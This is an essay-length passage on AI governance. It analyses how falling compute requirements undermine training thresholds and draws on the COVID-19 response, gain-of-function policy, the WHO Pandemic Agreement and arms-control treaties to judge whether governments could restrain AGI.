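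When governments act therefore matters a great deal. Before anyone has built an AGI, there is nothing to steal or distil, so a newcomer needs the full amount of compute. Afterwards, whoever gets a copy may need almost none. Barnett concludes that governments should prevent the training of such a model, because they could not verify that its owner had deleted every copy. Yudkowsky's scenario, in which five more actors have an AGI within two years, is much more believable if they steal or distil the first one than if all six invent theirs independently.

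### Three years of cheaper training

The table shows what it would take, after three years at different rates of improvement, to reach a capability that requires 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, about as much as Grok 4. It assumes that an H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, around 40% of its nominal speed, and costs $34,000, its launch price.

| Efficiency gain per year | Compute after three years (FLOP) | H100s for a 100-day run | Price of those chips | Time until the requirement falls below 10²⁶ FLOP |
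|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 × 10²⁶ | 145,000 | $4.9 billion | Never |
| 3× | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 5,400 | $180 million | 18 months |
| 6× | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 670 | $23 million | 11 months |
| 10× | 5 × 10²³ | 145 | $4.9 million | 8 months |
| 16× | 1.2 × 10²³ | 35 | $1.2 million | 7 months |
| 60× | 2.3 × 10²¹ | 1 | $34,000 | 5 months |

At 3× a year, only well-funded companies would have the capability after three years. At 16×, a small business could have it, and at 60×, so could one person with an expensive computer. If AI chips also kept improving at their recent rate of 49% more performance per dollar each year, prices would fall by a further factor of 3.3. The lower rows are somewhat doubtful because they assume that gains seen in huge runs continue down to tiny ones, and because a single chip would have trouble holding a large model in memory.

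The last column shows what happens to a legal threshold that nobody updates. Suppose a law forbids training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP because a run five times larger would be dangerous. Within five to eighteen months, a developer could legally build an equally dangerous system. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would last about one to three and a half years, but it would forbid many more harmless systems in the meantime. To stay equally strict, the law would have to divide its threshold by each year's efficiency gain, and inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters.

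Barnett similarly thinks that governments would probably also have to restrict some research to hold AI back for more than a few months. The table supports him if the threshold is just below the dangerous level, but a larger margin gives more time. If the dangerous system would take 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP today, a hundred times more than in the example, each period in the last column grows by about four years at 3× and by two years at 10×. The size of the margin is unknown because nobody knows how much compute the first AGI will take.

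A limit on chips would also slow progress without stopping it. Training compute has been growing 5× a year. If efficiency grows 3× a year, the two together equal a 15-fold increase in compute each year, and freezing the size of training runs would leave only the 3× from efficiency. Five years of such a freeze would bring as much progress as about two years without one, a delay of about three years. If efficiency grows 10× a year, the delay would be about two years. These delays are values of *D* in the earlier formula, the number of years an agreement holds competitors back.

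His concession to Ngo looks too generous given these figures. A 44-fold reduction over seven years works out to only about 1.7× a year. At 3× a year, the same reduction would take three and a half years, and at 10×, about twenty months.

Hidden chips would shorten these periods. If someone brought together all the smuggled chips in Epoch AI's middle estimate, they could already do a training run the size of Grok 4's in about three weeks. After three years at 10×, a secret project would need only 145 of those chips.

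#### Whether research would continue without more chips

These calculations assume that efficiency improves by itself, but researchers need compute to test their ideas. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a team at the University of Chicago reviewed past advances and found that the largest ones had needed a lot of compute to develop and test. Researchers could not have discovered them in small models and then scaled them up. A limit on large experiments would therefore delay some of the discoveries that would undermine it, and could last considerably longer than the table suggests.

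Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers whether AI could become extremely powerful on existing hardware. If AI systems could do AI research themselves, each improvement would produce better researchers, who would find the next improvement sooner. If this loop sped up instead of fizzling out, a limit on new chips would hardly matter. The outcome depends on how much additional progress a given increase in research effort brings, and the Epoch AI essay reports that estimates of this fall on both sides of the threshold for acceleration. A government that intends to rely on limiting chips therefore has reason to act before AI systems can replace human researchers, while the supply of those researchers still helps limit progress.

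### Measurements that would narrow the range

Much of this disagreement is over facts that researchers could check. The most useful experiment would repeat the comparison of old and new methods in much larger training runs, and include better data and the training developers do after the main run, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* left out. If the gains also depended on scale in those runs, small groups would be further from AGI than the faster estimates suggest.

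Someone should also try to reproduce a three-year-old model with as little computing power as possible, first without using the outputs of any larger model and then with distillation. The difference in computing power would show how much of the falling requirement comes from real progress and how much from copying. Governments could partly prevent copying by protecting weights and limiting access to the best models, but those measures would not contain ideas that have already been published.

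Companies could tell regulators how much compute they use, including after the main training run, where public figures are too sparse to show any trend. They could also test directly whether compute limits research by giving similar teams very different numbers of chips and counting what each team discovers. If the team with few chips kept up, a limit on hardware would delay AGI by a year or two at most. If it fell far behind, the same limit might work for a decade, and Yudkowsky's objection that somebody else will always build AGI soon afterwards would be much weaker.

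## What the response to COVID-19 shows about governments

A limit on chips would work only if it came early. The pessimists doubted that governments would act in time, or act sensibly even after a disaster. They had a general theory of why institutions fail, and from 2020 they could test it against the response to COVID-19.

### Why institutions leave solvable problems unsolved

Yudkowsky set out the theory in *Inadequate Equilibria*. He traced civilizational inadequacy to three causes:

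- The people who make a decision would gain little, or would lose, by doing what helps others.
- Decision-makers can't reliably learn what they need to know, even though somebody else knows it.
- A system is broken in several places at once, so nobody can improve it alone, although everyone could in principle move together to a better arrangement that would then be stable.

One of the book's examples is about infants who cannot absorb food and are fed through a drip. American hospitals used a product whose fat came from soybean oil, and some of the infants died of liver damage. European doctors had a version made with fish oil that seemed much safer, but the FDA had not approved it. All three causes are present here. Officials may lose their careers for approving a harmful product, but hardly anyone blames them for deaths that an unapproved product might have prevented. Parents had no good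 way to compare hospitals. A hospital that wanted to switch could do little unless regulators and insurers cooperated.

The FDA approved the fish-oil product in 2018, the year after the book appeared. An inadequate institution can therefore make the right decision after a long delay, but if AGI is near, such a delay may be enough to cause failure. The theory also explains failures better than it predicts them, because nearly every public decision involves officials with mixed incentives and incomplete information, and some of those decisions turn out well.

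### Soares's argument from gain-of-function research

Soares wanted a more specific test. In early 2021 he advised effective altruists, members of a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, to do everything they could to make governments sensible about biological risks. He regarded this as a practice run for AI. By October 2022 he had concluded that the practice run had failed, and his argument went roughly as follows:

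1. COVID-19 was an enormous warning shot, which cost trillions of dollars and tens of millions of lives.
2. Banning gain-of-function research after such a pandemic is far easier than restraining AI.
3. People made a valiant effort and achieved approximately nothing. The world was nowhere near a global ban, and the US government was still funding the research.
4. Nobody should therefore expect governments to coordinate on AI, even after a warning shot.

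Soares argued that banning the virus research would be easier than restraining AI. Governments often fund the research, and he thought the only people pushing for it were half a dozen researchers who found it cool and possibly helpful. With AI, enormous economic forces favour rushing ahead, and the argument for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract. Instead of a ban, he would also have accepted an equivalent or better feat of coordination that experts on biological risk preferred.

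He was surely right about the money. But COVID-19 was a less direct warning about gain-of-function research than his argument suggests, because nobody has established that the virus came from a laboratory. According to The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*, most scientists still think it probably spread from animals, while several US agencies favour a laboratory leak with low or moderate confidence. An official who agreed with most scientists had less reason to restrict the research. People might agree more readily on the cause of an AI accident.

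Soares discussed two reasons people had given him for keeping their hopes in government. One was that AI might need only small and imprecise interventions. He said he did not really understand this view. He guessed that its supporters perhaps thought AI would go well by default, and governments only had to refrain from breaking up a company that was about to solve alignment. Or perhaps they thought the main danger was an authoritarian state building AGI first, and other governments have practice at opposing such states. He doubted that the view's supporters would accept his description of it.

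The other reason was the hope that sensible advisers would gain seniority. Soares asked why the voices of reason would be so much louder in 2041 than in 2021. He compared the hope to a party member's confidence that the party will become popular, win power and enact the policies its members like. His objection is strong against anyone who expects governments to start acting sensibly on their own, but weaker against someone with a particular measure in mind, such as control of the chip supply, which officials might adopt for their own reasons.

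### How much one failure proves

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, replied that a government can fail at one task and manage another that is objectively harder, because it is "big and diverse and crazy". He suggested keeping perhaps a 10% hope that governments would behave sanely about AGI, and said COVID-19 was only one example and not overwhelmingly strong evidence.

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates what he and Soares disagree about. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that governments can restrain AI. If governments that can restrain AI would restrict gain-of-function research with a probability of 90%, and governments that can't would do so with a probability of 50%, then seeing them fail to restrict it lowers the 10% to about 2%. Now suppose that competence at one task only weakly predicts competence at another, so that the two probabilities are 60%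 and 50%. The same failure then lowers the estimate only to about 8%. In the first case, success would matter less than failure, raising the estimate to 17%, as is usual with an easy test.

Another reader listed cases in which governments had responded strongly to a danger, sometimes before any harm occurred, including the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, the repair of computer systems before the year 2000 and the programme for tracking asteroids. This reader thought the outcome depends on factors such as whether the danger threatens decision-makers personally, whether they have a response ready, how suddenly the harm arrives and who advises them. These factors are more useful than a general judgment of governments' competence because one can check them for a particular danger. Governments already have some responses to AI, including export controls on chips.

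Rob Bensinger, then at MIRI, defended Soares, writing that Soares considered AGI much harder than any problem governments had ever handled successfully, including the year 2000 computer problem and asteroids. Bensinger argued that putting much hope in governments would require clear signs that outsiders can make at least one of them perform better than any government in history. He thought COVID-19 was probably the best available chance to look for such signs, and that none appeared. He did not want people to give up on governments altogether, since small gains might help and unprecedented things do sometimes happen, but he wanted plans that would still work if governments failed.

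If the bar is that high, however, the pandemic hardly affects the argument. Restraining AGI would have looked just as hard after an excellent response to COVID-19, and Bensinger himself called the claim overdetermined. The argument then depends mostly on the assumption that restraining AI is harder than anything governments have done, and whether that is true depends a good deal on how long chips come from only a few suppliers. Bensinger also said that Soares thought the best companies were much closer to clearing the bar than the best governments were. That comparison looks less favourable to companies than it did in 2022, now that Anthropic has withdrawn its promise to pause.

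### Hostility to technology, and the countries that did well

Yudkowsky had accused people who found hope in the pandemic of looking for a way to interpret a massive failure as a sign that governments would do the perfect thing next time. Ngo thought the pandemic showed how wary people are of new technology, as well as showing governments failing. Like Grace, he saw strong forces opposing some very valuable technologies. He asked the pessimists to argue, rather than assume, that similar opposition to AI would not matter.

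One reader objected that the world Ngo described would not contain gain-of-function research. Ngo granted most of this. He wrote that if the opponents of technology were even approximately rational, banning such experiments would be among their main priorities, and that they had once managed it but the ban hadn't stuck. So he predicted only that resistance might be an important factor, not that governments would ban the most dangerous technologies. That claim is fairly weak, but it undermines the step from "governments did not act wisely" to "governments will not get in the way".

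Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher who worked on epidemic modelling during the pandemic, said that early responses ranged from highly incompetent, as in the United States, to quite competent, as in Taiwan. He said Australia, Czechia, Vietnam, New Zealand and Iceland also did mostly sensible things at the start. He estimated that a good early response was only one or two standard deviations better than the median, so a bad one was not inevitable. He added that most governments facing a novel crisis copy what others do.

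One Australian resident reported in 2022 that about 0.37 people per thousand had died of COVID-19 in Australia, compared with 3.0 per thousand in the United States. Other readers thought the lockdowns and closed borders had done more harm than good. Kulveit answered that he was talking about the initial response, and that nearly everyone made mistakes later.

A reader suggested that the countries that responded well to COVID-19 did so largely because they had experience with SARS, an earlier and related disease, and no country has comparable experience with AGI. People can also picture how an infection spreads, masks and border closures are cheap compared with anything that would work against AI, and an AI, unlike a virus, might plan its own defence. Kulveit replied that policymakers had often misunderstood exponential growth. He thought that a good, well-placed adviser could make a large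 difference when politicians panic, as had happened with COVID-19. He added that the pandemic had never threatened states themselves, and some had even gained power from it, whereas AI might visibly threaten them.

Kulveit's evidence shows that a sensible national response is possible, but international restraint needs several governments to respond sensibly at once. New Zealand could protect itself from the virus by closing its borders, but it could not protect itself from an AGI built in California. Few countries could build an AGI soon, so perhaps only two or three governments would need to respond well, instead of two hundred. But one of them is the United States, which was Kulveit's example of a bad response.

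#### Whether anyone had really tried

A reader who had worked in Britain during the pandemic came to feel that influencing policy was easy, valuable and neglected. That impression fits poorly with *Inadequate Equilibria*, which suggests that easy improvements to public policy are rare. The reader also noticed that nobody in the discussion had given evidence of Soares's valiant effort, such as a list of campaigns or policy papers. If few people tried, the result is weak evidence of what governments will do when pressed.

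The United States did try to prepare for future pandemics. President Biden's administration included $30 billion for preparedness in a large spending bill, but the money was dropped during negotiations. A reader who knew the case thought the funding's supporters had enough connections to get it on the agenda but too little power to protect it from competing interests. Another, who worked on improving institutions, wrote that American campaigners normally allow six to ten years for a significant law and expect many failures. The law that lets Medicare, the public health insurer for older Americans, negotiate drug prices owed a lot to an eight-year campaign that cost $100 million.

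Soares gave his verdict very early by that standard, less than two years after the practice run began. But the same figures are discouraging for AI, because a campaign that takes six to ten years would come too late if AGI arrives in four.

### Slow progress and wasted warnings

Many people hoped that gradual progress towards AGI would give institutions the time they needed. Victoria Krakovna, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, used the pandemic to question this hope in May 2020. She took her definition of a slow takeoff from Christiano, who meant that the world economy would double over four years before it first doubled in a single year. A slow takeoff should allow people to learn from experience, act on warning signs and agree in time that there is a serious problem. Krakovna argued that COVID-19 had offered all three opportunities and that most institutions wasted them:

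- SARS and other epidemics had shown what to prepare for, but few countries applied the lessons.
- The danger was visible by February 2020, when many countries could have stocked up on protective equipment and tests, and they lost a month.
- As late as March, articles were still dismissing the disease as no worse than flu.

She concluded that slow progress might not be much safer than fast progress unless there were more competent institutions by the time general AI arrived. She was not very confident in the analogy, and the pandemic had changed her view of AI risk only slightly, because she already expected little of institutions.

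Shah disagreed with her on timing. Most institutions took about two months to act, from mid-January to mid-March. He thought this was too slow for a virus but would be more than fast enough if governments had several years to decide about AI. He conceded that AI might never produce the sense of crisis that made institutions move so quickly in March. Shah was also more optimistic than most about coordination. In a slow takeoff, he put the chance of extinction below 80%, and probably below 50%, purely because people could coordinate not to build powerful AI if alignment turned out to be impossible.

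Krakovna's best counterargument is that the relevant delay began long before January 2020. Experts had been warning about pandemics for years, which gave governments time to buy masks. The two months of the emergency are a poor guide to how officials behave while a danger is still a forecast. Another reader of her post expected AI risk to become a partisan issue, in which dangerous systems would easily find human allies. Something similar happened to the research that Soares chose as his test.

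### What has happened to gain-of-function research since

The ban that Ngo remembered came before the pandemic. In 2012 two American-funded teams published experiments in which they had altered H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets. In the summer of 2014, as The New Atlantis recounts, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were accidentally exposed to anthrax, a shipment to another laboratory turned out to contain H5N1, and somebody found smallpox in a cardboard box in a government refrigerator. None of these accidents involved gain-of-function research, but that autumn the government stopped funding such research on influenza, SARS and MERS while it worked out new rules.

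In 2017 the government replaced the pause with a system of reviews, which seems to have stopped very little. The New Atlantis found no sign that reviewers had rejected any proposal outright. Two paused projects resumed, and a third was approved with changes, but its funders then turned to alternatives. The project that later caused the most alarm, a set of coronavirus studies involving the Wuhan Institute of Virology, fell outside both the pause and the reviews. The government had reacted to a few accidents much faster than Soares's argument would suggest, but it did not keep the restriction for long.

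After COVID-19, the US government spent years developing a stricter policy on gain-of-function research and released it in May 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that the policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but President Trump ordered its replacement on 5 May.

The White House order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) told agencies to end federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China and other countries with inadequate oversight. It also told them to suspend such research in the United States at least until a new policy was ready, which was supposed to take 120 days but took 441. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, carried out the order through notices issued in May and June 2025,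 which are listed in its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July 2026, forbids federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and is likely to have any of seven results, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it evade immunity or recreating an extinct one. An independent body must review borderline projects. Institutions that break the rules can lose their federal funding and be ineligible for further funding for up to five years. The NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls this the first explicit prohibition of such work. Wain-Hobson (2026), who had criticised risky virology for years, welcomed the policy in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous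 GOF research* and wrote that it rules out experiments like those on bird flu in 2012.

The prohibition has large gaps, though:

- It applies to federal money. The government admits in a footnote that stopping all such research by Americans would require a new statute. The 2025 order had asked for a strategy on privately funded research within 180 days, but in July 2026 a working group was still going to explore the options.
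- Researchers make the first judgment about their own projects. The review body may audit up to 25% of the statements in which they declare that a project raises no concern.
- A later president can replace the policy, as Trump replaced the one from 2024.

The new policy is also not yet fully in operation. Agencies have until 18 October 2026 to set up the review body, and according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), the policy is expected to take effect in mid-November. The 2025 suspension continues until then.

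Scientists disagree about whether the government has targeted the right research. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that 40 projects have been on hold since 2025 and that about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, told reporters that the policy might prove either too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist, thought its purpose was to frighten people away from infectious-disease research in general. This is close to the intervention Ngo expected, one driven by distrust of a technology and only roughly directed at the danger.

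One reader asked in 2022 whether Soares would change his estimate if governments restricted gain-of-function research within the next year. The United States has since done more than "approximately nothing", though it took two and a half years. The pandemic very probably contributed, since the dispute over its origin turned a quarrel among specialists into a national one. The pressure came mainly from politicians who distrusted virologists, not from the patient advisers Soares had encouraged. A warning shot can therefore change national policy about five years later, but through people nobody planned to rely on, which gives little assurance that the policy will be well designed.

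Soares's premise, however, was about global bans, and it still holds for those. American funding rules don't bind laboratories funded by other governments or private donors. The policy "encourages global cessation" of the research, and the health department, HHS, invited other countries to join in ending it, but an invitation in a press release doesn't commit them to anything. Withdrawing money from projects in China doesn't stop China from funding them either. So even on Soares's easy test, one capable state has acted within its borders and international action has hardly begun.

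### The WHO Pandemic Agreement

Governments negotiated one treaty in response to COVID-19, the Pandemic Agreement. Talks began in December 2021, and the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted it in May 2025, after 124 countries voted for it in committee, none voted against and 11 abstained. It covers surveillance, preparedness and the supply of vaccines. It asks countries to guard against laboratory accidents, but it does not ban gain-of-function research or give the WHO power to change national laws. It is much more like a set of duties on people who continue their work than a limit on what they may do.

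Countries cannot yet join the pandemic agreement. They left the hardest question, how to share samples of dangerous pathogens and the vaccines that companies make from them, to an annex. The agreement does not open for signature until they adopt that annex, which is still unfinished. Poorer countries want a guaranteed share of the vaccines in return for their samples, and countries with large drug companies are reluctant to promise it. Once the annex is adopted, 60 countries must ratify the agreement before it comes into force.

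President Trump withdrew the United States from the negotiations in January 2025, when he also announced its withdrawal from the WHO, which took effect a year later. The US government now asks the world to stop gain-of-function research, but it has left one of the few places where it could have negotiated for that.

The agreement is some evidence against the claim that states cannot reach a common position after a disaster, since well over a hundred of them did so without American leadership. But its slow progress supports the pessimists. The treaty asks for no great sacrifice, yet nearly seven years after the outbreak it is still not in force. At this pace, a treaty prompted by a warning shot would come too late for an AGI two years away, but it might be in time for one ten or twenty years away, provided that states were willing to sign something much more demanding.

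## What arms control and other technology bans show

The Pandemic Agreement requires little of the states that will join it. Some older treaties require much more, and the record on nuclear weapons is the hardest for the pessimists to explain. In a late 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, Ngo suggested that a Yudkowsky of the 1930s would have called the true history of the bomb "insanely optimistic". This earlier Yudkowsky would have predicted that people could build a bomb in the back yard within thirty years of the first one, and that governments were not competent enough to prevent it. Ngo doubted that he himself could have found a compelling answer at the time.

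Yudkowsky partly agreed, saying that nuclear weapons had gone surprisingly well compared with history before 1946, because the great powers stopped fighting the largest wars they could sustain. He said AGI was almost the only thing he was this gloomy about, and that he worried less about biotechnology than many effective altruists did. His pessimism therefore depends on how AGI differs from nuclear weapons.

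### Why the bomb is the easier case

Besides the scarcity of uranium and centrifuges, Yudkowsky mentioned motives. The few great powers that had the bomb did not want anyone else to get it, and nobody gains by starting a nuclear war. He then listed three changes that would bring AGI "somewhere in the realm of nukes" and make him much more cheerful about a few great powers controlling it:

- AGI would produce wealth, but a more powerful AGI would produce no more of it.
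- AGI would consist entirely of hardware, with no software that could keep getting more efficient by orders of magnitude.
- The button that destroys the world would have a clear label.

Ngo objected that nuclear power also produces wealth. Yudkowsky replied that nuclear plants are more like narrow AI. Building more of them makes a country richer, and some designs help spread weapons, but no plant has a dial that produces more money the further it is turned up until, at some unmarked point, it ignites the atmosphere.

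The argument about software seems the strongest. However much engineers improve a bomb's design, it still needs kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, whereas the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. The lack of a known danger threshold is the easiest to change, since researchers could in principle find one, but so far their tests have left companies unsure where it lies.

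Ngo drew a more hopeful lesson from nuclear weapons. He argued that nobody could have described how arms control would work before anyone knew how to make a bomb, and that knowledge of uranium enrichment later made much better plans possible. He expected details about AI to help in the same way, and gave the example of limits on compute, which had seemed less promising before modern machine learning. Yudkowsky answered that a complicated thing isn't easier to control just because it has more parts. He added that governments had learned specific things about biological weapons and written specific treaties, but had still failed to control them.

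### A rule about what people want

Commenters on Soares's *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* looked for cases where governments had done better. Kaj Sotala, who has written on AI risk, recalled that Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had studied the question and concluded that "things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants to have them". The examples were chemical weapons (which are not very effective in modern war), CFCs (which industry could replace), and human cloning.

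This is one person's memory of another's research, but it fits some older history well. In 1899 governments meeting in The Hague banned the dropping of explosives from balloons for five years, when nobody could aim them. By 1907 aircraft looked more promising, and several great powers refused to renew the ban. Between the world wars Winston Churchill and others wanted to put air power under international control. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* describes this as one of the few broad calls to limit a technology because it was dangerous in itself. The disarmament conference of the 1930s collapsed, and every state that could afford bombers built them.

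A reader of Astral Codex Ten defended arms control by listing treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and on depleted uranium shells. But no treaty bans the shells, which armies value because they pierce tanks, and the lack of a ban supports Sandberg's rule.

But the rule can easily become circular, because after any successful ban one can claim that nobody wanted the thing very much. Testing the rule requires measuring demand before the ban, for example by what states spent or stockpiled. By that measure, the great powers had wanted chemical weapons a good deal, since the Soviet Union and the United States together held about 68,000 tonnes. The rule also covers only unwanted things, which leaves open how hard it is to ban things that states do want.

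### The plan to give the bomb to the United Nations

Nuclear weapons are a precedent for Yudkowsky's prediction that frightened officials would insist on having AGI first, though he didn't name one himself. A reader of Soares's post, jacob_cannell, pointed out that the physicist Leo Szilard realised a bomb was feasible and, with Einstein's help, persuaded the US government to take the idea seriously, which led the government to build one.

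The United States later proposed to give up its nuclear monopoly. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, looked for lessons for AI in this attempt. In March 1946 a group led by J. Robert Oppenheimer drafted the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, which assumed that inspections alone could not work. A new UN authority would own the world's fissionable raw materials and run every dangerous plant itself. It would spread the plants among several countries so that none would gain a great advantage if the scheme collapsed. States could run power stations on "denatured" fuel that was supposedly useless for bombs, though such fuel is not technically possible. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plan relied on transparency and cooperation instead of immediate punishment, so it depended on Soviet willingness to work with the United States.

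Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States, presented a harsher version on 14 June. In the speech, which Williams (2005) quotes, he offered the delegates "a choice between the quick and the dead". He had made several changes:

- Violators would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack.
- No member of the Security Council could use its veto in atomic matters.
- Private firms would keep more of the mining and refining.
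- The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources.

Because of the survey, the Soviet Union would reveal its secrets before the United States gave up anything important. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, since Washington could have abandoned the process early and lost little. Five days later Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order, with all states destroying their bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect. Each state would punish violators under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would stay.

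In the negotiations over the Baruch Plan, the United States and the Soviet Union each wanted the other to take the first risk. Talks on AI would have a similar problem if the leading country had to give up its lead and the country behind had to open its laboratories. A plan with many small steps might reduce the problem, but the Baruch Plan also had stages, and their order made it one-sided.

By mid-1946 neither the United States nor the Soviet Union expected much from the Baruch Plan, and both kept negotiating largely for propaganda. In December ten members voted for the plan while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the failure was "overdetermined" by mistrust and by conflicting interests around the world. This makes the failure hard to learn from, because removing any one obstacle would probably not have saved the plan.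 They also warn that it is a single case.

Pessimists can still cite the early talks on controlling nuclear weapons. The talks were hopeless within months, even though only one state had the bomb, few private profits were at stake, the world knew what had happened at Hiroshima, and a terrible war had just ended. In 1944 two science advisers had warned that other countries might catch up in four years. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and by 1959 there were more than 10,000 nuclear weapons.

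But the episode is also evidence that governments will sometimes consider radical measures. The US government adopted as official policy a plan for a UN body with more power over states than anything in the UN Charter. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this to the shock of the bomb and a sense that ordinary politics had failed. They also think that today's great powers know more about each other than the two sides did in 1946, and that their interests are less fully opposed.

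Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests that even the best people, negotiating in the best faith, can achieve nothing. But by Zaidi and Dafoe's account, little good faith remained by that summer, so the case is weak evidence of what sincere negotiators could do. The essay's suggestion that targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than one powerful monopoly seems better founded. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments created in 1957, is much weaker than Baruch's authority would have been, and it still exists.

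### Keeping the bomb to a few

In 1958 Ireland proposed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) came into force in 1970. Under the NPT, the five members that had tested a bomb before 1967 may keep their weapons but must negotiate in good faith on disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. In return, they may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes.

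In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. South Africa is the only country that built its own bombs and then gave them up. Grace counts non-proliferation among the world's impressive feats of coordination.

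Inspectors have missed a lot. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while the IAEA was visiting its declared sites, and the agency learned how large it was only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency's members then negotiated stronger inspection rules, which many but not all have accepted. States have also used force, as when Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, though Iran was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and denied wanting a weapon.

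### Germ weapons and poison gas

The Biological Weapons Convention should worry supporters of an AI treaty more than any other precedent. It forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but provides no inspectors. Britain proposed it in 1968, the United States gave up its own biological weapons in 1969, and the convention came into force in 1975.

The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three official keepers. It began expanding its programme at about the time it signed, and a nominally civilian organisation, Biopreparat, eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed tainted meat. Outsiders understood the programme's size only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

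Carl Shulman, who joined the conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky, thought the Biological Weapons Convention had no verification because the great powers did not care much about biological weapons. He said verification worked for nuclear and chemical weapons, which they did care about. He also noted that the convention allows defensive research, which he considered basically as dangerous as offensive research. For AI, the equivalent would be a "nice unenforced statement of AI safety principles" that everybody signs before building AGI anyway. Yudkowsky found this scenario incredibly plausible.

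The Soviet case is a problem for Sandberg's rule. Governments readily agreed to ban biological weapons because most thought them nearly useless, but the Soviet Union wanted them badly, and the treaty did nothing to stop it. A ban on something most governments don't want therefore needs inspectors as much as any other ban, if a single violator matters. The treaty's members discussed a verification protocol for years, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it doubted that inspections would catch cheating and feared they would expose its companies' secrets. AI companies would presumably raise the same objection about secrets.

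The ban on chemical weapons took longer to negotiate and has a better record. The Soviet bloc offered a draft treaty in 1972, negotiations continued through the 1980s, and the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997. Its inspectors watched the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons, the last of which the United States destroyed in 2023. They also inspect private chemical factories, because many harmless products share ingredients with nerve gas. The chemical industry helped design these inspections, which shows that companies don't always resist them.

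LawrenceC, one of Soares's readers, attributed this success to the weapons' limited usefulness. Gas had not broken the stalemate of the First World War, even when used on a massive scale, and LawrenceC argued that it is mainly good for terrorising weaker opponents. Because the great powers had little to lose by giving it up, moral arguments could persuade them, and they could then press smaller countries to comply. The record since 1997 is consistent with this. Syria joined the convention in 2013 but used sarin again in 2017, against people who could not retaliate, and Russia has used nerve agents to poison individuals while a member.

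### A chemical with substitutes

The Montreal Protocol restricted CFCs, profitable gases that were in everyday use in refrigerators, spray cans and factories. In that respect it is closer to AI than any weapons treaty. Two chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, and the Nordic countries proposed controls in 1983. Governments signed the protocol in 1987, and it came into force at the start of 1989.

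The Montreal Protocol at first required only a 50% cut in the main CFCs by 1998. The leading producers developed substitutes and stood to profit from selling them, and within five years governments had replaced the cut with a nearly complete ban. Richer countries paid poorer ones to switch, and members limited trade in CFCs with states that stayed out. Every country eventually joined.

Anyone with the right instruments can also detect cheating on the CFC ban from a distance. In 2018 scientists reported that the air contained more of one banned CFC than official figures could explain, and they later traced much of the excess to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again. Air sampling can't detect a secret training run, although satellites can find a very large data centre.

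Without the substitutes, the protocol might have stopped at a modest cut. A substitute for AI would have to provide most of the profit without most of the danger. Narrow systems for medicine or engineering might do that for some users, but they would not satisfy a company or military that wants a machine able to do everything.

### Scientists who stopped

Researchers have sometimes restricted their own work much faster than governments could have. When biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues in July 1974 to suspend certain experiments, and as far as anyone knows, they complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California, replaced the pause with rules on containment and continued to forbid a few experiments. The US government issued guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them two years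 later, when the feared accidents had not happened.

The pause on gene-splicing research lasted about seven months and ended before much money was involved. Genentech, which turned gene splicing into a business, was founded in 1976. The following year, a San Francisco team racing to clone the insulin gene used a biological tool that the government had not yet approved. Grace suggests that AI laboratories make an Asilomar-style agreement in advance about what they will do in particular situations. That could work for a while, but the AI industry is already much more developed than biotechnology was in 1975.

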